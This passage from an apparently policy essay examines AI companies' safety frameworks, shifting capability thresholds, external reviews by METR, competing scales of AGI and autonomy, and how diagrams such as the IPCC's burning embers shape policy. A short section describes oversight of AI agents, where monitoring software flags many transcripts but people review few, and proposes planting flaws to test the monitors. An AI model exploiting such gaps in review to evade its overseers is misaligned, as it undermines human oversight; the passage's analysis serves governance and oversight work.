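| Thresholds set in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "tiers" | Yes |
| Who sets them | The company | The company | The company, but the EU's AI Office can question them | The company |
| Numbered levels | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Yes | Yes, "in the extreme" | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable | No |
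| Legal force | None | None | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million |

GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators adopted most of the frameworks' vocabulary, including "threshold", "mitigation" and "framework", but not the safety-level numbers or the comparison with biosafety. This was probably for the best, because it avoided the confusion that WHO had tried to end.

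Ideas also passed back to the companies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the British government's paper, to the non-profit METR and to the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. A minister who consults Google DeepMind, the government paper and METR might conclude that three independent sources agree, when all three draw on the same work from 2023.

### How the thresholds moved as models approached them

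Anthropic first applied its stronger ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. That July, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it met that threshold.

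After these decisions, a company in practice had to show that a model lacked an ability to treat it as below the threshold, although the written test was whether the model had the ability. The new test is stricter and suits the uncertain science of evaluating models. It also lets a company announce that it has activated a safety level without saying that its model is dangerous, and outsiders can't tell from the announcement how close the model is to the threshold.

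Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been realistic, since few companies could stop such a person, but setting safeguards in advance is meant to prevent a company from adjusting them when it has to apply them.

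The threshold for AI research moved further. In March 2025 Anthropic had split it in two: the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically speed up progress. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

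Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) dropped the promise to pause, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and added an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors". In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company justified dropping the promise by arguing that the hardest safeguards only make sense if everyone adopts them, and that a developer that stopped alone would let less careful developers take the lead.

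That argument is serious, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By the time Anthropic reversed it, its models were close to the thresholds and governments had not made its competitors do the same. A commitment that depends on others acting is really a recommendation, and Anthropic now labels it as one. Anthropic removed the promise from its own policy but remained a signatory of the EU's Code, which still expects a company to stop if it finds a risk unacceptable.

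Like WHO in 2020, Anthropic had moved from fixed levels to case-by-case risk assessments. Both approaches have the same weakness, because the institution writing the assessment has an interest in the result. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered this weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

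Anthropic published four more versions of its framework between April and July 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to nine. One of them revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI has changed its framework less, but in August its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI published this a day after reaching the conclusion, faster than any law requires.

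### A threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's current threshold for AI research has two alternative conditions. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The threshold no longer refers to an entry-level researcher.

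The doubling applies to progress as a whole. Some readers of the February version had thought it might mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April. The two readings are far apart. Suppose that progress is the sum of two yearly rates of growth, *s* from better algorithms and *c* from more training compute. To double the sum while compute grows as before, the algorithms must improve at a new rate:

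*s′* = 2*s* + *c*

If *c* is between half of *s* and equal to it, *s′* is 2.5 to 3 times *s*. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses roughly this range. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to become about four to nine times as productive to reach *s′*. Cotra raises this to around ten because the easy discoveries run out. By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%. If the threshold meant doubling their productivity, Anthropic would have met it much earlier.

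Anthropic's public statements about the threshold changed within weeks, mostly in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared the versions. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended filing on November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models.

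Anthropic had said the day before, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall rate of progress. But someone who read only one statement would have formed the opposite impression from someone who read only the other. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

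There is a good reason to count a threshold as met on the basis of a forecast. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is over, so a company that waits for that evidence will always act late. But outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has not published which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when it expects it.

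METR had published its own findings five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They took no payment but used free computing from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

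The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The threshold is a doubling, so Anthropic might or might not have crossed it. The calculation also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability anywhere on the index, which nobody has shown.

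Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and state its overall conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement about documents they cannot see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

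METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked back at July. Anthropic's public report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

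The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a reasonable person would treat them as the same. But a threshold still requires a yes-or-no answer, and "less than a factor of 2" was literally accurate. An official who read only that phrase might have imagined a comfortable margin.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner lists the measures the policy plans for that point, including recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and more ambitious security research. On November 30, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

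ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay in training, but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. These differ because a company can hold back a release while it continues to train and use more powerful models internally. The confusion arose partly because the company had dropped its old rule, a written commitment to pause that reporters could have checked to see what it covered.

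### A checkable commitment or a self-set exam

In 2022, before these frameworks existed, an official who wanted to know whether a company took biological weapons seriously had only its word. Now there is a dated document listing abilities, tests and responses, and usually a record of every change. Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, and in 2024 it disclosed that one round of tests had been three days late. Outsiders found the narrowing of the security standard and the end of the pause promise because Anthropic had written both down. The activation of ASL-3 is also evidence that a threshold can lead a company to act before it is certain of the danger, as intended.

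Outside review has improved too, but the company controls the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, notes that Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, although a veto can influence reviewers even when unused. METR also has some stake in this kind of policy because it helped to invent it, but its reviews have been critical enough to suggest that this has not made it lenient.

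The more sceptical reading has support because a company chooses which abilities its thresholds cover, how to word and test them, and when to revise them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model that technically falls short of a threshold. If he is right, the judgement of the people who run the company matters more than the written threshold in both cases. The revisions of May 2025 and February 2026 fit the first prediction fairly well, because each relaxed a requirement that was about to become burdensome.

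SB 53 was supposed to make companies keep their safety commitments. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The state can therefore enforce the compliance framework but not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promises that attract the most attention. Because the state can enforce compliance frameworks, companies have a reason to promise less in them. The law requires companies to explain material changes to their frameworks, but it does not require them to maintain their earlier standards.

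Anthropic has also drafted legislation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the company's leaked draft of a federal bill, which was stronger than a rival bill in some respects but would have overridden a good deal of state law. A company with useful expertise should be able to propose legislation, but legislators still need people who can tell them what a draft omits, and few people outside the companies have seen the relevant evidence.

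Governments can check whether an AI company published a safety framework, ran its tests and explained its changes. They mostly cannot check whether a capability threshold is at the right level, because the company sets it and holds the data. The EU has gone a little further. Its AI Office can ask for a company's evidence and object to its reasoning, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the first judgement of acceptable risk to the company.

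Anthropic's most informative statement about its threshold in November was in a filing to sell shares. American law, which Anthropic cannot revise, punishes companies for misleading investors about serious risks in such filings. California's law also punishes false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not give the public a right to see the forecasts behind a company's decision.

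## Scales of general intelligence and autonomy

Safety levels such as Anthropic's link a model's capabilities to what its developer must do. Other scales only describe how capable an AI is or how much it does without a person, so readers have to decide for themselves what should follow. Policymakers often know these scales mainly by the terms for their highest levels, "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence". AGI usually means a machine about as capable as a person at most tasks, while superintelligence means one more capable than any person.

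### Levels of AGI

A team at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale in November 2023. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and argued that a good definition should describe a path instead of a single endpoint. They modeled their scale on the levels of driving automation, which they believed had led to clear discussions of policy.

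"Levels of AGI" rates AI systems on two axes, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, and has two values, narrow and general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Online crowd workers |
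| 1, Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL·E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

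A general system's level is the lowest it reaches across most tasks. ChatGPT was already competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues put it at Level 1. They advised developers to publish the levels each model reaches on different tasks, so that policymakers could see how uneven its abilities were. The news site The Decoder summed up the scheme in the subheading "On a scale of 0 to superhuman AI, ChatGPT is a 1."

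Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, also numbered 0 to 5, that describes how people use AI: not at all, as a tool, as a consultant, as a collaborator, as an expert that leads the work, or as an agent that acts alone. People can choose a low level even when the system could handle a higher one. A driving school, for example, would still want cars that learners have to drive themselves.

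Morris and colleagues also guessed how capable AI would need to be for each way of using it. An AI that leads the work would probably need to be an "Expert AGI", and full autonomy would probably need a Virtuoso AGI or a superintelligence. Companies have deployed agents without first confirming that they reach these levels. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and it did not first have to establish that Claude outperforms 90% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues had partly allowed for this, since a general system may be capable enough at particular tasks to lead them.

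The 2023 paper did not include a test, so nobody could have established it. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress and a public competition to build the tests. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that the lack of empirical grounding makes it harder for policymakers to design good rules.

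### One coding agent on seven scales

Different scales would assign different levels to a coding agent of late 2026 that can finish, without help, a programming job that would take a skilled person a day, but that sometimes fails at simple things, such as noticing that two instructions conflict.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff five stages of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators (AI that helps invent things) and organisations (AI that can do the work of an organisation). OpenAI placed itself at the first stage and close to the second.

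Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the SAE driving scale to grade an agent's autonomy, meaning its capacity to act without outside direction. They grade efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality separately, so each system gets an "agentic profile". Two of their examples, a Waymo taxi and ChatGPT-3.5, have nearly opposite profiles, because the taxi drives itself but does only one job, while the chatbot could discuss almost anything but only responded to prompts.

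*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5. An observer can watch the agent and press an emergency stop.

The scale with the most influence on reporting covers only AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Denain, Kwon and Ho, 2026) lists over sixty tasks that researchers at AI companies do, from choosing experiments to monitoring training runs, and rates how far AI has automated each one. The ratings, now usually written AL0 to AL5, are no use, marginal help, assistance, collaboration, AI-led work and autonomous AI. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves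 the result.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) also grades AI in research, from L0 to L4, but gives most weight to who checks the work.

| Scale | What it ranks | Roughly where the coding agent falls |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, performance | Skill compared with people | Level 3 or 4 at programming, perhaps Level 2 as a general system |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | How a person uses the AI | Level 4 for the day-long job, Level 2 for a quick question |
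| OpenAI's five stages | The kind of thing AI can do | Stage 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Four properties, separately | High autonomy and fairly complex goals, but effects limited to the software it can reach |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 3, 4 or 5, depending on its settings |
| AL0 to AL5 | How far AI has automated each research task | AL4 for writing code, lower for choosing what to research |
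| *AutoResearch AI* | Who does the research and who checks it | L2 |

The same agent can be at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale and L2 on the scale in *AutoResearch AI*. AL4 allows for a person who approves the result, whereas *AutoResearch AI* keeps an agent at L2 as long as people have the final say on whether the work is right, however much of it the agent did. A legislator who heard "level 4 of 5" would probably think that people were barely involved, while "level 2 of 4" sounds like a halfway point.

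The agent's level on Feng's scale can change in seconds. If the user switches off requests for approval, their role changes from approver to observer, though the model is the same. Changes in settings can also make a label outdated. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, puts grammar checkers at L1 of another scale based on the car levels because they only make suggestions, but notes that they now often correct errors without asking.

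### Why uneven ability defeats a single number

The developers of a model for mathematics and web search rated the AI tools they used to build it on another scale from L1 to L5. According to *ZGCM-1* (2026), the tools reached L4 at running experiments and deploying the model, but only L2 at designing its architecture and learning algorithm. Averaging those ratings gives L3, which is too low for the first kind of work and too high for the second.

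Morris and colleagues rate a system by the lowest level it reaches across "most" tasks. This rule avoids averaging but has its own problem. Suppose there are ten equally important kinds of cognitive task. Agent A is at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on four, the 60th on three and the 20th on three. Agent B is at the 60th percentile on all ten.

If "most" means more than half, both agents are at Level 2. But if Agent A is better than 99% of programmers, it might write very good software for attacking computer networks, while Agent B would not. If "most" means nine out of ten, Agent A drops to Level 1 and looks less capable than Agent B. Under the more-than-half rule, Agent A needs to improve on only two of its middling tasks to have six at the 99th percentile. It would then go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, even though its three worst abilities had not changed.

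Morris and colleagues did not specify what percentage of tasks a system must master to reach a given level, though they expected it to be very high. A single level also does not show the order in which a system acquires skills, which they noted matters for safety. They gave the example of an AI that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

### One road, a fixed order and a finish line

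Numbered stages suggest that AI develops in a single sequence. OpenAI's five stages start with chatbots, but AlphaFold, which can't hold a conversation, was already transforming the study of proteins before ChatGPT existed. A policymaker who used the stages to classify AI systems would have no obvious place for AlphaFold.

These scales also suggest a fixed order, which AI has not followed. In 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, by running about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. That surely counts as innovation, the fourth stage, yet the third stage, agents, was still incomplete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

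The top level of a scale looks like a goal, whether or not anyone should reach it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) calls its last two levels "Baby AGI" and "Full AGI", names that suggest the first should grow into the second. By contrast, *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) presents a scale for large shared research facilities whose designers aim for Levels 3 and 4, not Level 5. They consider an unsupervised system too risky where a failure is very expensive and many teams share the equipment.

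Treating general intelligence as a single threshold also encourages countries to race to reach it. Morris and colleagues mention that the first nation to achieve superintelligence might gain a large geopolitical or military advantage, an idea that fits easily into the Cold War analogy American policymakers already used for China. Without a single threshold, it is much harder to say who is winning or to argue that coming second would be a disaster.

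Companies also set dates for reaching the levels on their scales. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and later said that, by its own measurements, it had one. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These dates give governments some warning and OpenAI's staff a target, though OpenAI adds that rapid self-improvement by AI is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

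### "AGI" in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues match this definition to their Level 4. They match several other well-known definitions to Level 2, and they match Level 1 to the view of two researchers that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. A minister who hears that AGI is two years away therefore needs to ask which definition the speaker is using.

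The definition of AGI was worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's investment gave it rights to all of OpenAI's technology except AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The definition in OpenAI's charter left the board a good deal of discretion, so Microsoft had reason to want a test that could be verified. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial one. AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors the maximum profit they were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under this test, a very profitable chatbot might have qualified as AGI when a more capable system that ran at a loss would not.

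Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed self-declared AGI in a podcast interview two months later and suggested economic growth of 10% a year as a better benchmark. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. In April 2026 they revised the deal again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of what its technology could do. Both companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition, but they ended up relying on a date instead. Legislators who want to attach duties to "AGI" will probably find the term at least as hard to define.

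### "Superintelligence" in diplomacy

Morris and colleagues define superintelligence as a general system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. The American government now uses the term much more loosely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the White House's September 2026 Accord on Super Intelligence as a sign of interest in letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, which concerns systems that exist today. The paper addresses its recommendations to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

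The same month, after a summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. China's account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

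Washington seems to mean advanced AI in general, including military systems, while Beijing emphasizes control. Neither position depends on a machine that outperforms every human. This vagueness probably helped, because it let the two governments start talking without agreeing on what they feared, much as the scientists and amateur collectors in Star and Griesemer's study could work together on a museum. The same vagueness would be a problem in a treaty. If the two countries promised not to build superintelligence, one could count its rival's latest model as a violation while the other maintained that superintelligence did not exist yet.

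### The case for a common scale

Without a shared scale, each company describes its progress in its own way, and outsiders can't compare their progress. Epoch AI hoped its task list would give AI developers a common vocabulary. Within three months, OpenAI had sorted its agents' work using Epoch AI's categories, and Anthropic had adopted the ratings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI.

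The results are an example of early notice. Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and it at least collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous. The rise over six months is hard to ignore, though an official who saw only the August figure might have found it modest. In November the California Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require similar reporting, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

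The figures need careful reading, though, because Claude helped produce them. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report that explains the levels by comparison with self-driving cars, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Epoch AI had already called its own ratings "quite subjective", and using a rater that shares the blind spots of the system it rates does not make such ratings less subjective.

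Levels of autonomy also don't measure speed. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore proposes levels such as "3x AI", for a system that in effect triples the speed of research labour. This speedup is closer to what worries people about AI research, but it is harder to observe than who did a task.

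Pistillo and colleagues support reporting by level but warn that an overall share can hide the most important information, whether AI leads entire lines of research. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with ten tasks in each, and AI leads 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. People would still lead most of the work in every line if those tasks were spread evenly, but if they were concentrated, AI could be leading every task in five lines. Those lines might already be improving the next model with very little human input. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line that AI leads throughout.

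*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, finds that defining AGI by levels makes it harder to shift the criteria than a yes-or-no definition does. But Google DeepMind wrote the Levels of AGI, and the audit finds no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. A government that adopted them would be enforcing categories that a company could rewrite, as California does with the safety frameworks.

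### Adding a second dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the basic assumption behind most autonomy scales, that people lose control as machines do more. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, admits to having repeated it in a textbook. He proposes treating automation and human control as separate axes. A bicycle has high human control and little automation, while an airbag has high automation and little human control because nobody has time to approve its deployment. Modern cameras do a great deal automatically while the photographer still decides what to shoot. Shneiderman argues that most designers should aim for this combination of high automation and high human control, which a one-dimensional scale cannot represent.

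Other proposals choose different dimensions. *OS-MAP* (2025) tests agents on 416 everyday computer tasks, sorted by how much the agent must do alone and how widely its skills must transfer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grew out of a large company's efforts to govern its own agents, grades what an agent can do separately from what it is permitted to do. It puts advanced coding agents at the fourth of its five capability levels. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) uses five dimensions of "agenticness", including how well an agent learns and whether it stays consistent over time.

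More dimensions describe an agent better, but they are harder to remember, and people usually reduce them to one number, as The Decoder's subheading did. For lawmakers, two are probably enough: what a system can do and what its owner lets it do. A government can't easily make an existing model less capable, but it can restrict the model's permissions. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar pair for AI research, plotting the automation level against the resources agents can use without asking, especially computing power. An agent at AL4 that can only tidy code is much less worrying than one at AL4 that can start its own training runs.

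Shneiderman's axis of human control is the hardest to measure, because a company can formally keep a person in charge who has little real control. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the human reviewers. American airports already test security staff this way, by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

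## Diagrams and graphs

Shneiderman's two axes are a drawing as well as an argument. A definition can leave open how far apart two categories are, but a diagram has to put each one somewhere, and readers draw conclusions from the placement. Height suggests rank, colour suggests danger or permission, and a larger area suggests more of something. A sloping line suggests how fast something is changing and usually where it is heading. These claims may appear nowhere in the accompanying text. For example, a chart that gives the six driving levels columns of equal width makes the steps between them look equal, though SAE says the levels have no order.

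### The "burning embers"

The best-studied example comes from climate policy. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science for governments, put a two-part diagram in a summary for policymakers. The left half plotted projections of global temperature, the highest reaching about 6 °C of warming by 2100. The right half had five columns, one for each "reason for concern", such as extreme weather. Each column changed from white through yellow to red as the temperature rose, and red meant more severe or widespread risk. The scientists who made it called it the "burning embers" diagram.

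*The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) draws on interviews with 11 scientists who worked on the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram between 1999 and 2009. After months of assessing research on the effects of warming, the IPCC's authors wanted a picture that summed up their text. The text could say that a risk grows with warming without giving a temperature, but the diagram had to show where each colour began. Few studies of the effects existed at the time, so the authors chose these temperatures using personal judgement.

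An early draft of the embers diagram ran from green to red, like the "traffic light" for global warming that other researchers had drawn about ten years earlier, which turned amber at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and red at 2 °C. The authors rejected green because it would suggest that some amount of warming was safe, which they did not believe. They put the five columns in the order that looked best, with the yellow patches forming a diagonal that rises across most of the chart, and a reader could easily mistake this diagonal for a finding.

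The scale can also mislead readers. The IPCC measured warming from 1990, while politicians usually measure it from before the industrial era. When a 2009 conference report added the politicians' 2 °C limit to the diagram, the line was at about 1.4 °C on the axis. Someone who looked for the limit at the number 2 would have placed it about 0.6 °C too high.

The diagram was missing from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Many authors were new and did not want to adopt the old scheme unchanged. Late in the process, some of them updated the diagram after all and presented it at the meeting where governments approve the summary. The underlying chapter did not include it, so government delegations could object on procedural grounds. Stephen Schneider, who led the chapter, said that four countries dependent on fossil fuels "accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was too much of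 a judgement. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* quotes the journalist Andrew Revkin, whose sources identified the four as the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Mahony and Hulme also blame a tight schedule and objections from senior scientists in the working group.

Schneider's account suggests that some officials expected a picture to have an effect that the same judgements in words would not. It is good evidence of what they believed, but it does not establish that they were right.

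Schneider and his colleagues published the new version in a scientific journal in 2009. Red began at lower temperatures than in 2001, so anyone who compared the two saw danger moving down towards the present. Mahony and Hulme point out that scientists had learned more and revised their judgements, and that the risks themselves had not changed in this way. In 2014, when the IPCC published another version, Mahony wrote in the blog post *Red mist descending* that the headline was "it's worse than we thought", as it had been for earlier updates.

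People also used the diagram in ways its creators had not planned. In 2004 Schneider and Michael Mastrandrea treated the temperatures at which the five columns turned red as data, and used them to build a probability curve for "dangerous" climate change. They calculated that climate policy could cut the chance of it from about 45% to nearly zero. The 2001 diagram had blended many uncertain judgements into a blur of colour, and the new calculation converted the blur back into exact numbers. Mahony and Hulme summarise this as "Point becomes blur, blur becomes point." Greenpeace's *After purple, will we be heading towards black?* uses the diagram to explain when climate change becomes dangerous, and takes its title from the colour that the IPCC added above red.

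Mahony and Hulme conclude that the burning embers diagram is a good guide to roughly when danger might begin but a poor record of evidence, because nobody can trace a patch of colour back to particular studies. It also doesn't show where the harm falls, since each column covers the whole world. Zommers, Marbaix and Fischlin later argued in *Burning embers* (2020) for a more transparent and robust way of producing the diagram. They did not suggest abandoning it, and by then it was one of the IPCC's best-known products.

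### The chart of driving levels

SAE issued its first chart of the six levels of driving automation in 2016, according to SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019). In July 2018 it showed car executives a redrawn version meant to make the standard more "consumer friendly" (Brooke, 2018, *SAE unveils new consumer-focused graphic for J3016 automated-driving standard*), and it promoted the new chart widely in 2019. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes that SAE writes the standard for people in the industry and tailors only the chart to the public. Most people, including most legislators, therefore know the standard through the chart.

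The main change was a split into two colours, with Levels 0 to 2 in blue and Levels 3 to 5 in green. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* explains that SAE wanted to fix the problem of people using "autonomous" and "self-driving" both for cars that could only stay in a lane and keep their speed and for cars that could handle whole trips. According to the chart, you are driving at the blue levels "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", but not at the green levels, even if you are in the driver's seat.

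The chart's two colours were an improvement because they suggest two different situations, while a row of six numbers suggests gradual progress. The chart also describes the person's job, which SAE did not add to the names of the levels until September 2026.

The chart still makes claims that the standard doesn't. It colors Level 3 green, though the person has to take over when prompted, and the IPCC had dropped green because people read it as safe. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the latest version of the chart before the 2026 revision, also describes a Level 5 feature as one that can drive "everywhere in all conditions", while the standard requires only that it can drive wherever a typical person could. A feature that stopped in a blizzard would meet the standard but not the chart's description. The chart also gives automatic emergency braking and blind-spot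 warnings as examples of Level 0, so a reader might think that a car needs them to be at Level 0, when a car with no automation at all is at that level too.

The 2021 chart corrected none of this. According to SAE International's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation Refined for Clarity and International Audience*, the organisation updated the chart to give new guidance on its trademarks and left the 2019 content unchanged. The standard behind the chart did change in 2021, clarifying the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 and adding definitions for people who assist or drive vehicles remotely. A chart and its text can diverge like this because different audiences use them.

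### The AI Act's pyramid

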